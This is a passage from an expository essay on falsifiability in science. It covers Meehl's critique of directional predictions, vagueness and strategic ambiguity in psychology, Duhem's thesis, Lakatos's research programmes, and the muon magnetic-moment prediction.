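Patra and Jha cite a comparison of standard psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Selective publication probably explains much of the gap. A 44% success rate could come from worthless directional predictions tested in very large studies or from good theories tested in studies with low power, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

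### Making several predictions at once

Another solution is to keep the directional predictions but require more of them. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, called this multiple corroboration, and Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, developed it. Leventhal attributes the weak support that Meehl described to the directional predictions rather than the significance tests. A typical experiment can test several of a theory's directional predictions, and the theory gains reasonable support if all or most of them succeed.

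If five predictions are independent, a worthless theory gets them all right one time in 32. With ten predictions, it gets at least eight right about 5% of the time. But Meehl's survey suggests that the predictions will seldom be independent. If the pupils who use the app also get more attention from their teachers, they may do better in reading, spelling and vocabulary for that one reason. Three correct predictions would then support the theory little more than one would.

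The difficulty is worse for someone reviewing many studies. Meehl's *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) lists ten factors that distort tests of weak theories. These factors are usually large, they work in opposite directions, and nobody knows their size in a given case. Meehl concludes that a reviewer who counts successes and failures learns almost nothing about the theory.

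Some predictions are more precise than a direction but less precise than a number. Swoyer and Monson suggest predicting a range, the shape of a curve or how several groups will rank. A random guess at the order of four groups has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. The order also has to be hard to guess without the theory. They note that nobody would be impressed by a prediction that 20-year-olds run faster than 40-year-olds and 40-year-olds faster than 60-year-olds.

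### Should psychologists imitate physicists?

In a January 2026 blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman admitted that he had missed Meehl's comparison with physics on earlier readings. In his account, physicists test the model they care about, and they learn something when enough data show that it fails, as happened with circular orbits. Psychologists instead test a null hypothesis they never believed, so rejecting it shows them only that they now have enough data to estimate a larger model.

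Gelman nevertheless does not want psychologists to build and test strong models like those of physics. He thinks too much goes on in a person's head, so even the best-known quantitative theories of human behaviour, such as prospect theory (an account of how people weigh gains and losses), are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit the data. He wants researchers to build the best model they can, expect it to fail, and improve it as more data come in.

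One reader asked why psychologists should not test strong models, given that models in physics are imperfect too. The question is a good one because Gelman's own method needs models that can fail in informative ways. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury by a known amount, and astronomers learned from this where to look for a better theory. The claim "The app raises scores" can only be wrong about the direction of the effect. Gelman is right that a psychologist who predicted a gain of exactly 0.3 would be pretending to know too much. But in 1978 Meehl asked only for approximate values with rough tolerances, or for ranges and orderings where even those were unavailable.

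Another reader pointed out that predictions in physics often depend on constants that physicists have to estimate, so they are narrow ranges. If so, psychologists can gradually make their predictions more like those in physics. A prediction that the app will raise scores by between 0.2 and 0.4 is far less precise than Einstein's prediction of 1.75 arcseconds. But in the example above only 14% of the true differences lie in that range, so a worthless theory that made this prediction would pass a perfect experiment about one time in seven, instead of the one time in two it would pass by predicting only the direction.

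## Can a vague claim be refuted, and how do its defenders keep it alive?

A vague claim can be refuted. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a tape measure is enough to show that a grown man who measures 1.50 metres is not tall. Many psychologists complain that theories in their field survive whatever the data show, and they blame vague wording. Borderline cases explain only a little of this survival. Theories are protected mostly by what their defenders do when a result goes against them.

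### What a measurement can settle

Popper sorted observations into those that a claim excludes and those that it permits. A vague claim such as "he is tall" also has borderline cases between the two, but it clearly excludes a height of 1.50 metres, so that height is a potential falsifier.

Philosophers disagree about what happens in the middle group, and therefore about why heights below it refute the claim. Fine considers all the ways of making a vague word completely precise. A sharpening of "tall" gives it an exact cutoff, and a reasonable sharpening respects the clear cases, so the cutoff may be 1.78 or 1.84 metres but not 1.40. On this theory, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

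| Man's height | "Over 1.78 m" | "Over 1.81 m" | "Over 1.84 m" | "He is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | false | false | false | false |
| 1.80 m | true | false | false | neither |
| 1.95 m | true | true | true | true |

On this account, a vague claim can be false even when it is about borderline cases. Suppose a witness says that a suspect 1.81 metres in height is tall and that another, at 1.82 metres, is not. Both men are borderline cases, so neither half of the statement is true or false by itself. But no cutoff for "tall" includes the shorter man and excludes the taller one, so the whole statement is false on every sharpening of "tall".

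Timothy Williamson, who thinks that "tall" already has an exact cutoff, has a simpler explanation. We can know that a man of 1.50 metres is below the cutoff without knowing where it is. The cutoff depends on how millions of people use the word, and a small change in their usage would move it, so anyone who named the right figure would only have made a lucky guess. If the cutoff is 1.81 metres, "he is tall" is false of the man of 1.80 metres, though nobody can refute it. On Fine's account there is no such hidden falsehood. But the two accounts agree about which measurements refute the claim, so a critic of a vague theory need not choose between them.

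A defender of a vague claim might try to protect it further with the sorites paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next. It seems to follow that a person 36,500 days old, or nearly 100 years, is a child. Someone who had claimed that only children came to a party could then count a guest of that age as a child.

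Fine and Williamson both reject the second premise. Fine holds that it is false on every sharpening of "child", because each sharpening sets a last day of childhood, though different sharpenings set different days. Williamson holds that there is one last day, and we don't know which it is. The logician George Boolos pointed out that we can also reject the premise directly, because it implies that if a one-day-old is a child, so is a centenarian.

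Vagueness therefore protects a claim only in borderline cases, though some vague words have a much wider range of these than "tall" does. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 30 researchers, mostly clinical psychologists, thought it reasonable to expect a "substantial, sustained, and potentially severe" wave of mental illness. None of these adjectives has a cutoff, but Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, still counts the prediction as wrong. A *Lancet* task force had reviewed almost 1,000 studies from nearly 100 countries and found that distress rose in the first months, but that most measures had returned to earlier levels by mid-2020. A rise that mostly disappears within months is not "sustained" under any reasonable cutoff.

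The same researchers also wrote that the pandemic increased the *risk* of suicide. Official figures from 21 countries showed no detectable increase in suicides between April and July 2020. A defender can reply that the risk rose but something else offset it. Defining "increase" more sharply would not rule out this reply, because the prediction was about risk, not the number of suicides.

### Adler's thousand-and-first case

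Popper had met the same difficulty in Vienna in 1919, while helping the psychologist Alfred Adler in his social work with children. Adler traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper told him about a child who did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler easily explained the case, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

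Popper complained that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as further support. Such cases, however numerous, show only that Adler could describe them in his own terms. Popper illustrated the problem with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save it. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation, which means redirecting an impulse into something admirable.

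More exact terms would not have solved this. Even if Adler had had a questionnaire that measured feelings of inferiority to two decimal places, both men might have scored 7.43, and the theory would still not have implied which of them would drown a child and which would save one. Popper wrote that the lack of exactness was not what had worried him about these theories.

Popper thought that analysts should agree beforehand which observations would refute their theory, and he doubted that they had ever discussed it. The concept of ambivalence would make agreement difficult, since a patient's love and hatred for his father can both be signs of it. Freud wrote in 1925 that analysts' own suggestions might have prompted most of the dreams they used, and that this would not make the results less reliable.

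The theories themselves may still have had potential falsifiers. Popper made up both men by the water, and an admirer's ability to explain any behaviour does not prove that the theory permits all of it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in the 1980s that some of Freud's claims were testable. Freud had attributed paranoia to repressed homosexuality, so paranoia should become rarer where people no longer have to hide being homosexual. If Grünbaum is right, Popper's story mainly counts against the conduct of Adler and anyone else who explains cases without looking for one that would not fit.

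### Changing what the claim covers

Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, describe two such habits among researchers. They call a theory ambiguous if it is open to several interpretations, including cases philosophers would call vague or unspecific.

In theory stretching, the defender reads the claim more broadly than before to cover data outside its original scope. The researcher Susan Rvachew complained in 2021 that this had happened three times in her recent work. Each time, she submitted evidence against a theory, the editor sent the paper to the theory's author, and the author replied that the theory could stretch to cover the data.

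In post-hoc precision, the defender reads the claim more narrowly after seeing the data. Suppose a scientist claims that people who live in neighbourhoods with "variability" in resources act more impulsively. The data support this where resources fluctuate over time, but not where some blocks are always richer than others. The scientist then writes as if the claim had always been about fluctuation over time.

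Each extra reading of a vague claim makes the claim more likely to succeed by luck. Meehl showed that a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of an effect will be right half the time in a large enough study. If its defender can choose between two unrelated readings afterwards, the chance that at least one is right rises to three in four, and with five readings it is 31 in 32. The readings are often related, which lowers these chances, but nobody outside the laboratory knows how many the defender would have accepted.

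Revising a claim to fit the data is how people learn, and Frankenhuis and colleagues have no objection if the author does it openly. The mistake is counting the same data as support for the revised claim. The neighbourhoods that suggested "fluctuation over time" could not have refuted it, so a test would need other neighbourhoods.

A third move, which needs no new data, is to make a bold claim, retreat to a safe one when challenged, and then act as if the bold claim had survived. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move after the motte-and-bailey castle, in which a lightly defended courtyard (the bailey) lies beside a fortified mound (the motte).

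Suppose a salesman tells a school board that a reading app "transforms" how children learn, and a board member cites a trial in which the app raised scores by only 0.05 standard deviations. The salesman replies that surely nobody denies the value of practice. He is right about practice, but the trial tested the app, and no reasonable reading of "transforms" covers a gain that small. The trial refutes his original claim, but the board may not notice because he has switched to one that sounds similar, and he can even accuse the critic of being unreasonable.

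The retreat would be fine if the salesman admitted he was giving up the first claim. His pitch at the next school will show whether he has, since he will either repeat "transforms" or drop it.

### A hypothesis about groups

Frankenhuis and colleagues examine one published hypothesis in detail. In 2016 the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Sarah Ainsworth and Kathleen Vohs proposed that groups produce better results if their members are "individuated" than if their selves "blend into the group". Frankenhuis and colleagues ask six questions of it:

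- Are the terms clearly defined?
- Are the relations between them specified?
- Are the assumptions explicit?
- Is there a formal model?
- Is it clear where the theory applies?
- Is the theory the same from one paper to the next?

They answer no to all six. The article discusses relay teams, families, universities, corporations, armies and governments, but it leaves unclear whether the hypothesis covers every group, including kindergarten classes and Bob Dylan fans. For a sports team, "better results" fairly clearly means winning more matches. For a company, it could mean higher profits or higher morale, and a change that raises profits may drive employees away. Frankenhuis and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is too ambiguous to falsify.

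The grammar of the hypothesis also makes it harder to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts "All people have ten toes", which one person with eleven toes refutes, with "People have ten toes", which can be true despite exceptions. "Groups will produce better results" could be either kind of statement. If it is about all groups, one company that does worse with individuated members refutes it. If it is about groups in general, that company may be an exception, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many exceptions would refute it.

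Fine's rule suggests a slightly milder verdict. If individuation made every kind of group worse by every measure of success, the hypothesis would be false on all its readings, so it does have potential falsifiers. But six kinds of group and just two measures of success already give a critic 12 combinations to test, and a study of corporate profits covers only one. No experiment anyone could afford would refute the hypothesis, which in practice protects it nearly as well as having no potential falsifiers.

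Frankenhuis and colleagues chose this example because it was prominent. They consider it typical of the social sciences, though one example cannot show how typical it is. They also think the hypothesis could be useful in leading researchers to ask which groups and results matter.

### Why unclear theories can pay

Frankenhuis and colleagues use a simple model to show that the way science gives credit could favour ambiguous theories even if researchers are not trying to avoid refutation.

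In the model, a researcher who does precise work gets a useful, repeatable result in a proportion p of studies. Each success earns a credit of 1 and each failure earns nothing, so the average credit is p. A researcher who does ambiguous work can make something of almost any result and earns an average credit of q, which is between 0 and 1. Precise work costs c_L in time and resources for each study, and ambiguous work costs less, c_H. The average gains are

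precise work: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_L = p − c_L

ambiguous work: q − c_H

Precise work is the better choice if p − c_L is greater than q − c_H. Moving the credits to one side and the costs to the other gives p − q > c_L − c_H. Since c_L is greater than c_H, we can divide by the difference between them:

(p − q) ÷ (c_L − c_H) > 1

Precise work yields a larger net gain than ambiguous work only if its extra credit exceeds its extra cost. Suppose that a precise study earns an average of 0.4 credits (p) and costs 0.3, while an ambiguous study earns an average of 0.3 credits (q) and costs 0.1. After ten studies, a researcher doing precise studies has earned 4 credits at a cost of 3, a net gain of 1. A researcher doing ambiguous studies has earned 3 credits at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. The ratio of extra credit to extra cost is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, so ambiguous work yields the larger net gain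 even though it earns less credit.

With q at 0.3, the success rate that precise work needs rises quickly with its extra cost:

| Extra cost of precise work | Precise work pays better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 or more | never |

Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest that research communities could give less credit to ambiguous work or make precise work easier, for example by training more people to build formal models. If ambiguous work earned 0.15 in the example above, the ambiguous researcher's net gain would fall to 0.5, below the precise researcher's.

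Giving some credit to precise predictions that fail would also help. The model sets this credit at zero. If it were r, precise work would earn an average of p + (1 − p) × r, and in the example it would earn more than vague work once r was above one sixth. Haeffel argues for a change of this kind because science progresses when scientists find out they were wrong, yet psychologists find it hard to publish refutations. Journals accept Registered Reports before the results are known, so a study is published whether or not its prediction succeeds.

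In the model, ambiguous writing can spread without anyone being dishonest. If ambiguous work brings more grants and jobs, people who write that way by habit will become more common. Reviewers may add to the effect. Smaldino coined "RAPPing", for "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision", after another researcher complained that grant panels attacked explicit models and let vague ones through. A proposal can avoid the objection that its sample is too small by not stating a planned sample size.

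Frankenhuis and colleagues call this a toy model, and it has no measured values for p, q or the costs. In the model, q is also fixed, although a researcher whose theory fits everything might lose credit as colleagues noticed. The model shows that ambiguity could spread without bad intentions, but not how often it does.

### Too unclear to be wrong

The metascientist Anne Scheel goes further, arguing that most claims in the psychological literature are so underspecified that attempts to evaluate them empirically are bound to fail. This is according to the summary of a Stanford Psychology Podcast interview about her 2022 paper, *Why Most Psychological Research Findings Are Not Even Wrong*.

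*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives an example of an underspecified claim, "stress impairs memory performance". The stress could be acute or chronic, and physiological or perceived. The memory could be recall or recognition, and short-term or long-term. These choices alone produce 16 readings, and an experiment on one leaves the other 15 untested. If stressed people remember more, a defender can add that stress sharpens the mind, although that contradicts every reading of the original claim.

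Scheel's argument seems at first to conflict with the many failures recently reported in psychology, because it is hard to see how so many claims could fail if they cannot be wrong. *To Be FAIR* cites reviews in which most preregistered hypothesis tests did not support the hypothesis, and Haeffel notes that only about half of psychological findings hold up in large replication projects.

An experiment always tests something specific. Researchers cannot study "stress" in general, so they put students' hands in ice water and count the words the students recall afterwards. The prediction about ice water can fail, but the failure counts against the theory only if the theory implied the prediction. "Stress impairs memory" does not imply anything about ice water until someone adds what counts as stress. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing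 Hypotheses*, call the steps from theory to test a "derivation chain". They want psychologists to spend more time on the missing steps, such as forming concepts, developing valid measures and finding the conditions under which an effect no longer occurs.

Loose reasoning from a theory to its predictions can also produce contradictions. In 1976 the psychologist Richard Harris formalised a published version of cognitive dissonance theory, which deals with the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He derived three consequences that conflicted with one another, and two of them contradicted what the theory's proponents expected.

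Much research in psychology does not connect its predictions to a specific theory. In *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues examined 2,225 articles from a leading journal. Of these, 1,605 used the word "theory" or "theories", but only 15% of those (about 11% of all the articles) claimed to test a prediction from a specific theory. The articles mentioned 359 theories, most of them only once.

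These figures do not show how many claims were too vague to test, since a hypothesis can be clear without coming from a theory. The coders' initial agreement rate is more relevant to Scheel's point. Before they discussed their disagreements, pairs of trained coders agreed only 74% of the time on whether an article claimed to test a specific theory, which was not much better than chance.

### Measuring ambiguity

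Several recent studies measure something close to the ambiguity of published claims. In *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025), coders labelled the role of each sentence in several hundred abstracts, such as background, method or result. In 11% of the abstracts, at least one sentence was so unclear that the coders could not agree on its role even after discussion. But a sentence can clearly be a result and still be too vague to refute, so the proportion of vague claims could be much higher or lower.

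*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different fields. The ratings were lowest in the humanities and social sciences and highest in the formal sciences, and hedges were nearly universal in most fields. The ratings measure how firmly authors commit to their claims, not how precise the claims are. For example, "stress may impair memory" is weaker than "stress impairs memory", but it has the same 16 readings.

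Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest counting how many ways researchers interpret the same claim. A 2018 project unintentionally did something similar. In it, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and they reached different answers. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the project in 2021 and found that the teams disagreed partly because they had answered different versions of the question.

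Formal notation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark built from descriptions of research ideas, has a category for symbols and rules that could lead two people to compute different things. In one case, a reader could not tell what a pair of double bars meant, and the author explained that they meant the size of a set. Such ambiguities are at least easy to fix, because the reader can point to the symbol and the author can define it.

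A general count of untestable claims would require a general measure of ambiguity, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that no principled one exists yet. Scheel's "most" is therefore best read as an expert's judgement, which the examples make plausible but none of these studies tests.

### Declared vagueness and preregistration

Frankenhuis and colleagues think vague theories can be useful. When scientists first study a phenomenon, they may not know which categories to use, and an exact definition may divide it in the wrong place. Researchers will also interpret a loose idea in different ways and look for different evidence, and some may find something. Popper also thought untestable ideas could be valuable. He gave the example of Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC whose myth about the origin of living things anticipated evolution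 by trial and error.

Their condition is that authors declare the vagueness. An author can explain the problems with a definition, or admit that two assumptions conflict. Readers then know that later studies should first work out what the idea means, and the author can't as easily cite every result as confirmation, though the idea is no easier to refute.

With preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. A scientist who has registered a prediction about "fluctuations in monthly income over two years" cannot later present a difference between city blocks as the predicted result, because readers can check the registration. Popper asked something similar of psychoanalysts, that they state in advance what would refute their theories.

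How much protection preregistration gives depends on how precisely the hypothesis is worded. If the hypothesis mentions only "variability", both readings remain open. Frankenhuis and colleagues mention a proposal to write preregistrations in machine-readable form, which forces researchers to settle such questions. They also recommend stating which results would count against the theory as well as against the hypothesis.

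Preregistration also does not reveal choices that researchers made before registering. *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* describes "*h*-hacking", in which researchers interpret a theory selectively to get a hypothesis that is likely to succeed. They might emphasise one mechanism and ignore another that suggests the opposite result. They can then register the hypothesis and test it honestly, and the theory gains support from a prediction that it never clearly made.

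Preregistration has not done much to connect hypotheses to theories either. In McPhetres and colleagues' sample, about 16% of the preregistered articles tested a specific theory, compared with 13% of the others. Haeffel considers preregistration and similar reforms necessary but insufficient, because they make individual studies more transparent but do not make anyone revise or abandon a theory that a study contradicts.

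A registration also binds only the people who wrote it. Even if Rvachew had registered every detail of her studies in advance, the theory's author could still have told the editor that the theory covered the results. To prevent that, the author would have had to commit, before Rvachew collected her data, to a list of results that the theory excludes.

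## Can a precise claim escape refutation too?

Newton's theory of gravitation makes much more precise predictions than any theory in psychology, and in the early 19th century it gave the wrong positions for Uranus. Most astronomers kept the theory. They could do so without stretching its meaning, because the prediction also depended on other assumptions, such as the number of planets, and one of those could have been wrong.

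### Duhem's argument about groups of hypotheses

Pierre Duhem thought that every test in physics leaves this way out. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from his 1906 book, argues that an experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which Léon Foucault tested in 1850. The argument has four steps:

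1. The hypothesis that light consists of projectiles does not by itself imply any speed for light in water.
2. Newton added assumptions about how air and water attract and repel the projectiles. Together with the hypothesis, these imply that light travels faster in water than in air.
3. Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water.
4. At least one of the hypotheses in the group is therefore false.

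Nothing in these steps shows which one. Duhem thought that physicists could have kept the projectiles and built a new system of optics that agreed with Foucault's experiment, if they had considered it worth the trouble. (Einstein did bring back particles of light in 1905, though of a very different kind.)

Physicists have defended precise hypotheses against failed predictions by changing another assumption. Franz Neumann had a hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, bright and dark bands should appear where a certain reflected beam crossed the incoming one. He found no bands, but his prediction also assumed that the brightness of light measures the kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis survives if brightness measures potential energy instead.

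Duhem thought some sciences had this problem more than others. A physiologist who believes that the front root of a spinal nerve controls movement can cut the root and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling. A physicist needs instruments, and anyone who reads an instrument trusts the theories behind it. So the equipment that makes a precise test possible also adds assumptions that may be wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

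In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, the philosopher Donald Gillies (1995) objects that some laws of physics can be refuted on their own. Kepler's first law implies that a planet's positions lie on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If enough observed positions do not lie on such an ellipse, the law is false, and no other hypothesis about the solar system can save it. Newton's first law cannot be refuted this way. It implies that a body free of outside forces keeps a constant velocity, but if we see a body speed up, we can always suppose that a hidden force is acting on it. Poincaré imagined invisible molecules exerting such a force.

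Duhem could reply that nobody observes a planet's position in space. Astronomers see only its direction from a moving earth, and to work out its position they need the earth's path and a correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Gillies's distinction is still useful, because astronomers can check those assumptions independently, for example by observing stars. Newton's theory also needs the assumption that nothing else is pulling on the planet, and no set of observations can fully establish that.

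### One missing planet found, another never found

John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier thought predictions of Uranus's position were wrong because they left out a planet. Assuming that Newton was right, each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within 52 minutes of arc of a predicted position, less than two moon widths away. The planets all lie close to one circle around the sky, and a random point on that circle would be that close to Neptune only about one time in 200.

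Le Verrier tried the same solution for Mercury, whose orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed a planet closer to the sun, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, during eclipses and when it should have crossed the face of the sun. Some reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them. The discrepancy was tiny, so a small error in some auxiliary hypothesis must have seemed the most likely explanation. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy.

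Logically, the two cases were alike. Each time, Newton's theory and a set of auxiliary hypotheses implied an orbit that astronomers did not observe. The fault was in an auxiliary hypothesis the first time and in Newton's theory the second. Duhem thought that scientists have to make such choices by "good sense", which logic cannot replace. After Foucault's experiment, for example, Jean-Baptiste Biot stopped defending the projectile theory, although he could have kept defending it without contradicting himself. But good sense is not very reliable. In 1915, during the war, Duhem himself dismissed relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

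### Ad hoc rescues and research programmes

Popper wanted a rule that depended less on judgement. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he allowed scientists to save a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the whole system more testable. The hypothesis that an unseen planet, Neptune, was disturbing Uranus passes easily, because anyone with a good telescope and a star map could look for the planet at the predicted place. "Some unknown influence disturbs Uranus" would fail, because it fits any orbit Uranus might have. Philosophers call such a hypothesis ad hoc.

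But the Vulcan hypothesis also satisfies Popper's rule, because it was a definite claim about a planet that astronomers could look for. So the rule does not separate the good rescue from the bad one at the time astronomers proposed them. It applies only to what the defenders did next, and they would have broken it if they had said that Vulcan was there but that nothing could ever detect it.

The rule also doesn't prevent someone from endlessly rescuing a theory with new testable hypotheses. The philosopher Imre Lakatos told a story about a planet that strays from its Newtonian path. A physicist proposes an unseen planet. When a new telescope fails to find it, the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust hides it. When a satellite finds no dust, the physicist proposes that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. Each proposal can be tested and fails its test, but Newton's theory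 is never refuted.

Lakatos therefore judged the whole series, which he called a research programme. Costa (2025) summarises Lakatos's account in *Evidence and Elimination*. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that researchers change when predictions fail. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only shield the core from contrary results. The search for Neptune was progressive, while the search for Vulcan and the story of the straying planet were degenerating.

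However precisely researchers state the hard core, it is safe from refutation because they have decided to protect it. Lakatos set no date by which they must stop, since a degenerating programme can recover. Mercury's orbit troubled astronomers for more than 50 years, and for most of that time they had no better theory to switch to. Lakatos did ask people who stay with a failing programme not to deny its poor record.

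### Sharing out the blame

Probability theory is more useful than logic for judging where the fault is likely to lie. Suppose astronomers are 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that they know all the planets that matter. A prediction based on both then fails, so at least one is wrong. If the failure was equally likely whether the theory, the list of planets, or both were wrong, Bayes's rule lowers their confidence in the theory to 78% and in the list to 13%, so they should look for an unknown planet.

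If they had been 99% sure of the list, the same failure would have reduced their confidence in Newton's theory from 90% to 8%. A failed prediction therefore counts mostly against whichever assumption was less certain, and each unsuccessful search for Vulcan gave more reason to doubt Newton's theory.

Costa reconstructs both episodes with Bayes factors, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes. For Uranus, the question is whether the errors in its predicted positions follow the pattern that an unseen planet would produce. The Bayes factor in favour of a planet is

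B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²)

z measures how closely the errors match the pattern, and λ measures how large an effect the planet might have had compared with the noise in the observations. The first part of the formula is a penalty for letting the size of the planet's effect vary to fit the data. Costa gives no figures for Uranus, but as an example, with λ at 100, a weak match (z = 2) gives a factor of 0.7, slightly against the planet, and a strong match (z = 5) gives a factor of about 24,000 in its favour.

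The formula takes the planet's position in the sky as given. Adams and Le Verrier had to infer the position too, by looking for the one that fitted best, so their hypothesis should get a larger penalty than the formula gives.

For Mercury, Costa assumes that Vulcan could have had an effect of any size around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds per century. On that assumption the observed 43 arcseconds already favours general relativity by about 400 to one. Costa then treats the failed searches as a measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and a standard error of 5 arcseconds. That makes an effect of 43 almost impossible, and the factor rises to more than 10¹⁷. (No planet search could count against the adjustable law of gravity that Jefferys and Berger considered.)

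This enormous number depends heavily on the assumed standard error of the searches:

| Assumed standard error of the searches (arcseconds per century) | Bayes factor for general relativity over Newton with Vulcan |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | about 1.8 million |
| 20 | about 2,900 |

General relativity is favoured in every row, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Costa is only partly right to claim that the Bayesian approach dissolves Duhem's problem, because it always compares whole packages of hypotheses. The calculation eliminates only Newton's theory combined with Vulcan. Eliminating Newton's theory altogether would require a list of every other package that includes it, and Duhem had already objected that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possible hypothesis.

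Costa also describes a programme as progressive if its changes raise the probability it gives to the data. Lakatos required new predictions as well, so a change that neatly explains an old anomaly without predicting anything new could satisfy Costa but not Lakatos.

### The muon's magnetic moment

Physicists have recently had to decide what was at fault when a much more precise prediction failed. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation implies that g, a number describing the magnet's strength, is exactly 2. Other particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make g slightly larger, and physicists call half of the excess, (g − 2)/2, the muon's anomaly. It is about 0.00116592. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and most of their forces, should predict it exactly.

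*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gave the prediction agreed by a large group of theorists, 116,591,810 ± 43 in units of 10⁻¹¹. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured 116,592,089 ± 63. The gap was 3.7 times its standard error, and many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible.

Fermilab, near Chicago, then measured the anomaly more precisely. Its physicists kept muons circling in a magnetic ring and timed how fast their magnetic axes turned relative to their direction of travel. If g were exactly 2, the two would turn together. People outside the team had set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency so that the analysts could not steer towards an expected answer. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*,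 reported the final result, which brought the average of all the measurements to 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, very close to Brookhaven's figure.

However, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) had revised the prediction to 116,592,033 ± 62 in an update with the same title as the 2020 paper. The gap was now 38 ± 63, and they concluded that theory and experiment were not in tension.

The new prediction has a wider margin as well as a higher value, so imprecision might seem to have saved the Standard Model. We can check this by changing one thing at a time:

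| Prediction | Measurement | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 value and margin | Brookhaven | 279 | 76 | 3.7 |
| 2020 value and margin | 2025 average | 262 | 45 | 5.8 |
| 2020 value, 2025 margin | 2025 average | 262 | 63 | 4.2 |
| 2025 value and margin | 2025 average | 38 | 63 | 0.6 |

Particle physicists usually require a ratio of five before they announce a discovery, and the old prediction would have given a ratio above that. The wider margin alone would still have left a serious conflict. The gap closed because the predicted value rose by 223.

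About 90% of the rise came from one auxiliary input, hadronic vacuum polarisation, which is the effect of particles made of quarks that appear and vanish around the muon. It makes up less than 0.01% of the anomaly but causes most of the uncertainty. In 2020 the theorists inferred it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles, and obtained 6,931 ± 40. The other method, lattice QCD, calculates the effect from the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. Its 2020 result, 7,116 ± 184, was too uncertain to be useful.

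Confidence in both inputs then changed. A new collision experiment in Novosibirsk, CMD-3, disagreed with an older one, KLOE, by more than five standard errors. The theorists found no reason to discard either result and no sensible way to average them. Meanwhile, lattice calculations had improved. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) notes that the first one with an error below 1% had suggested a higher value before the CMD-3 result. The 2025 prediction uses a lattice average of 7,132 ± 61. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, count 17 papers by eight collaborations behind that average.

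The crude lattice estimate of 2020 was therefore much closer to the present value than the precise estimate that theorists preferred. The lattice estimate's margin of error was wide enough to include the present value and reached almost down to the precise estimate.

The lattice value can be tested elsewhere, which is a reason to accept the change as more than an ad hoc fix. If the value is right, some of the older collision experiments must have been wrong. The timing is weaker evidence. The theorists posted their new prediction on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final result, but they already knew roughly what to expect because Fermilab had published similar figures in 2021 and 2023.

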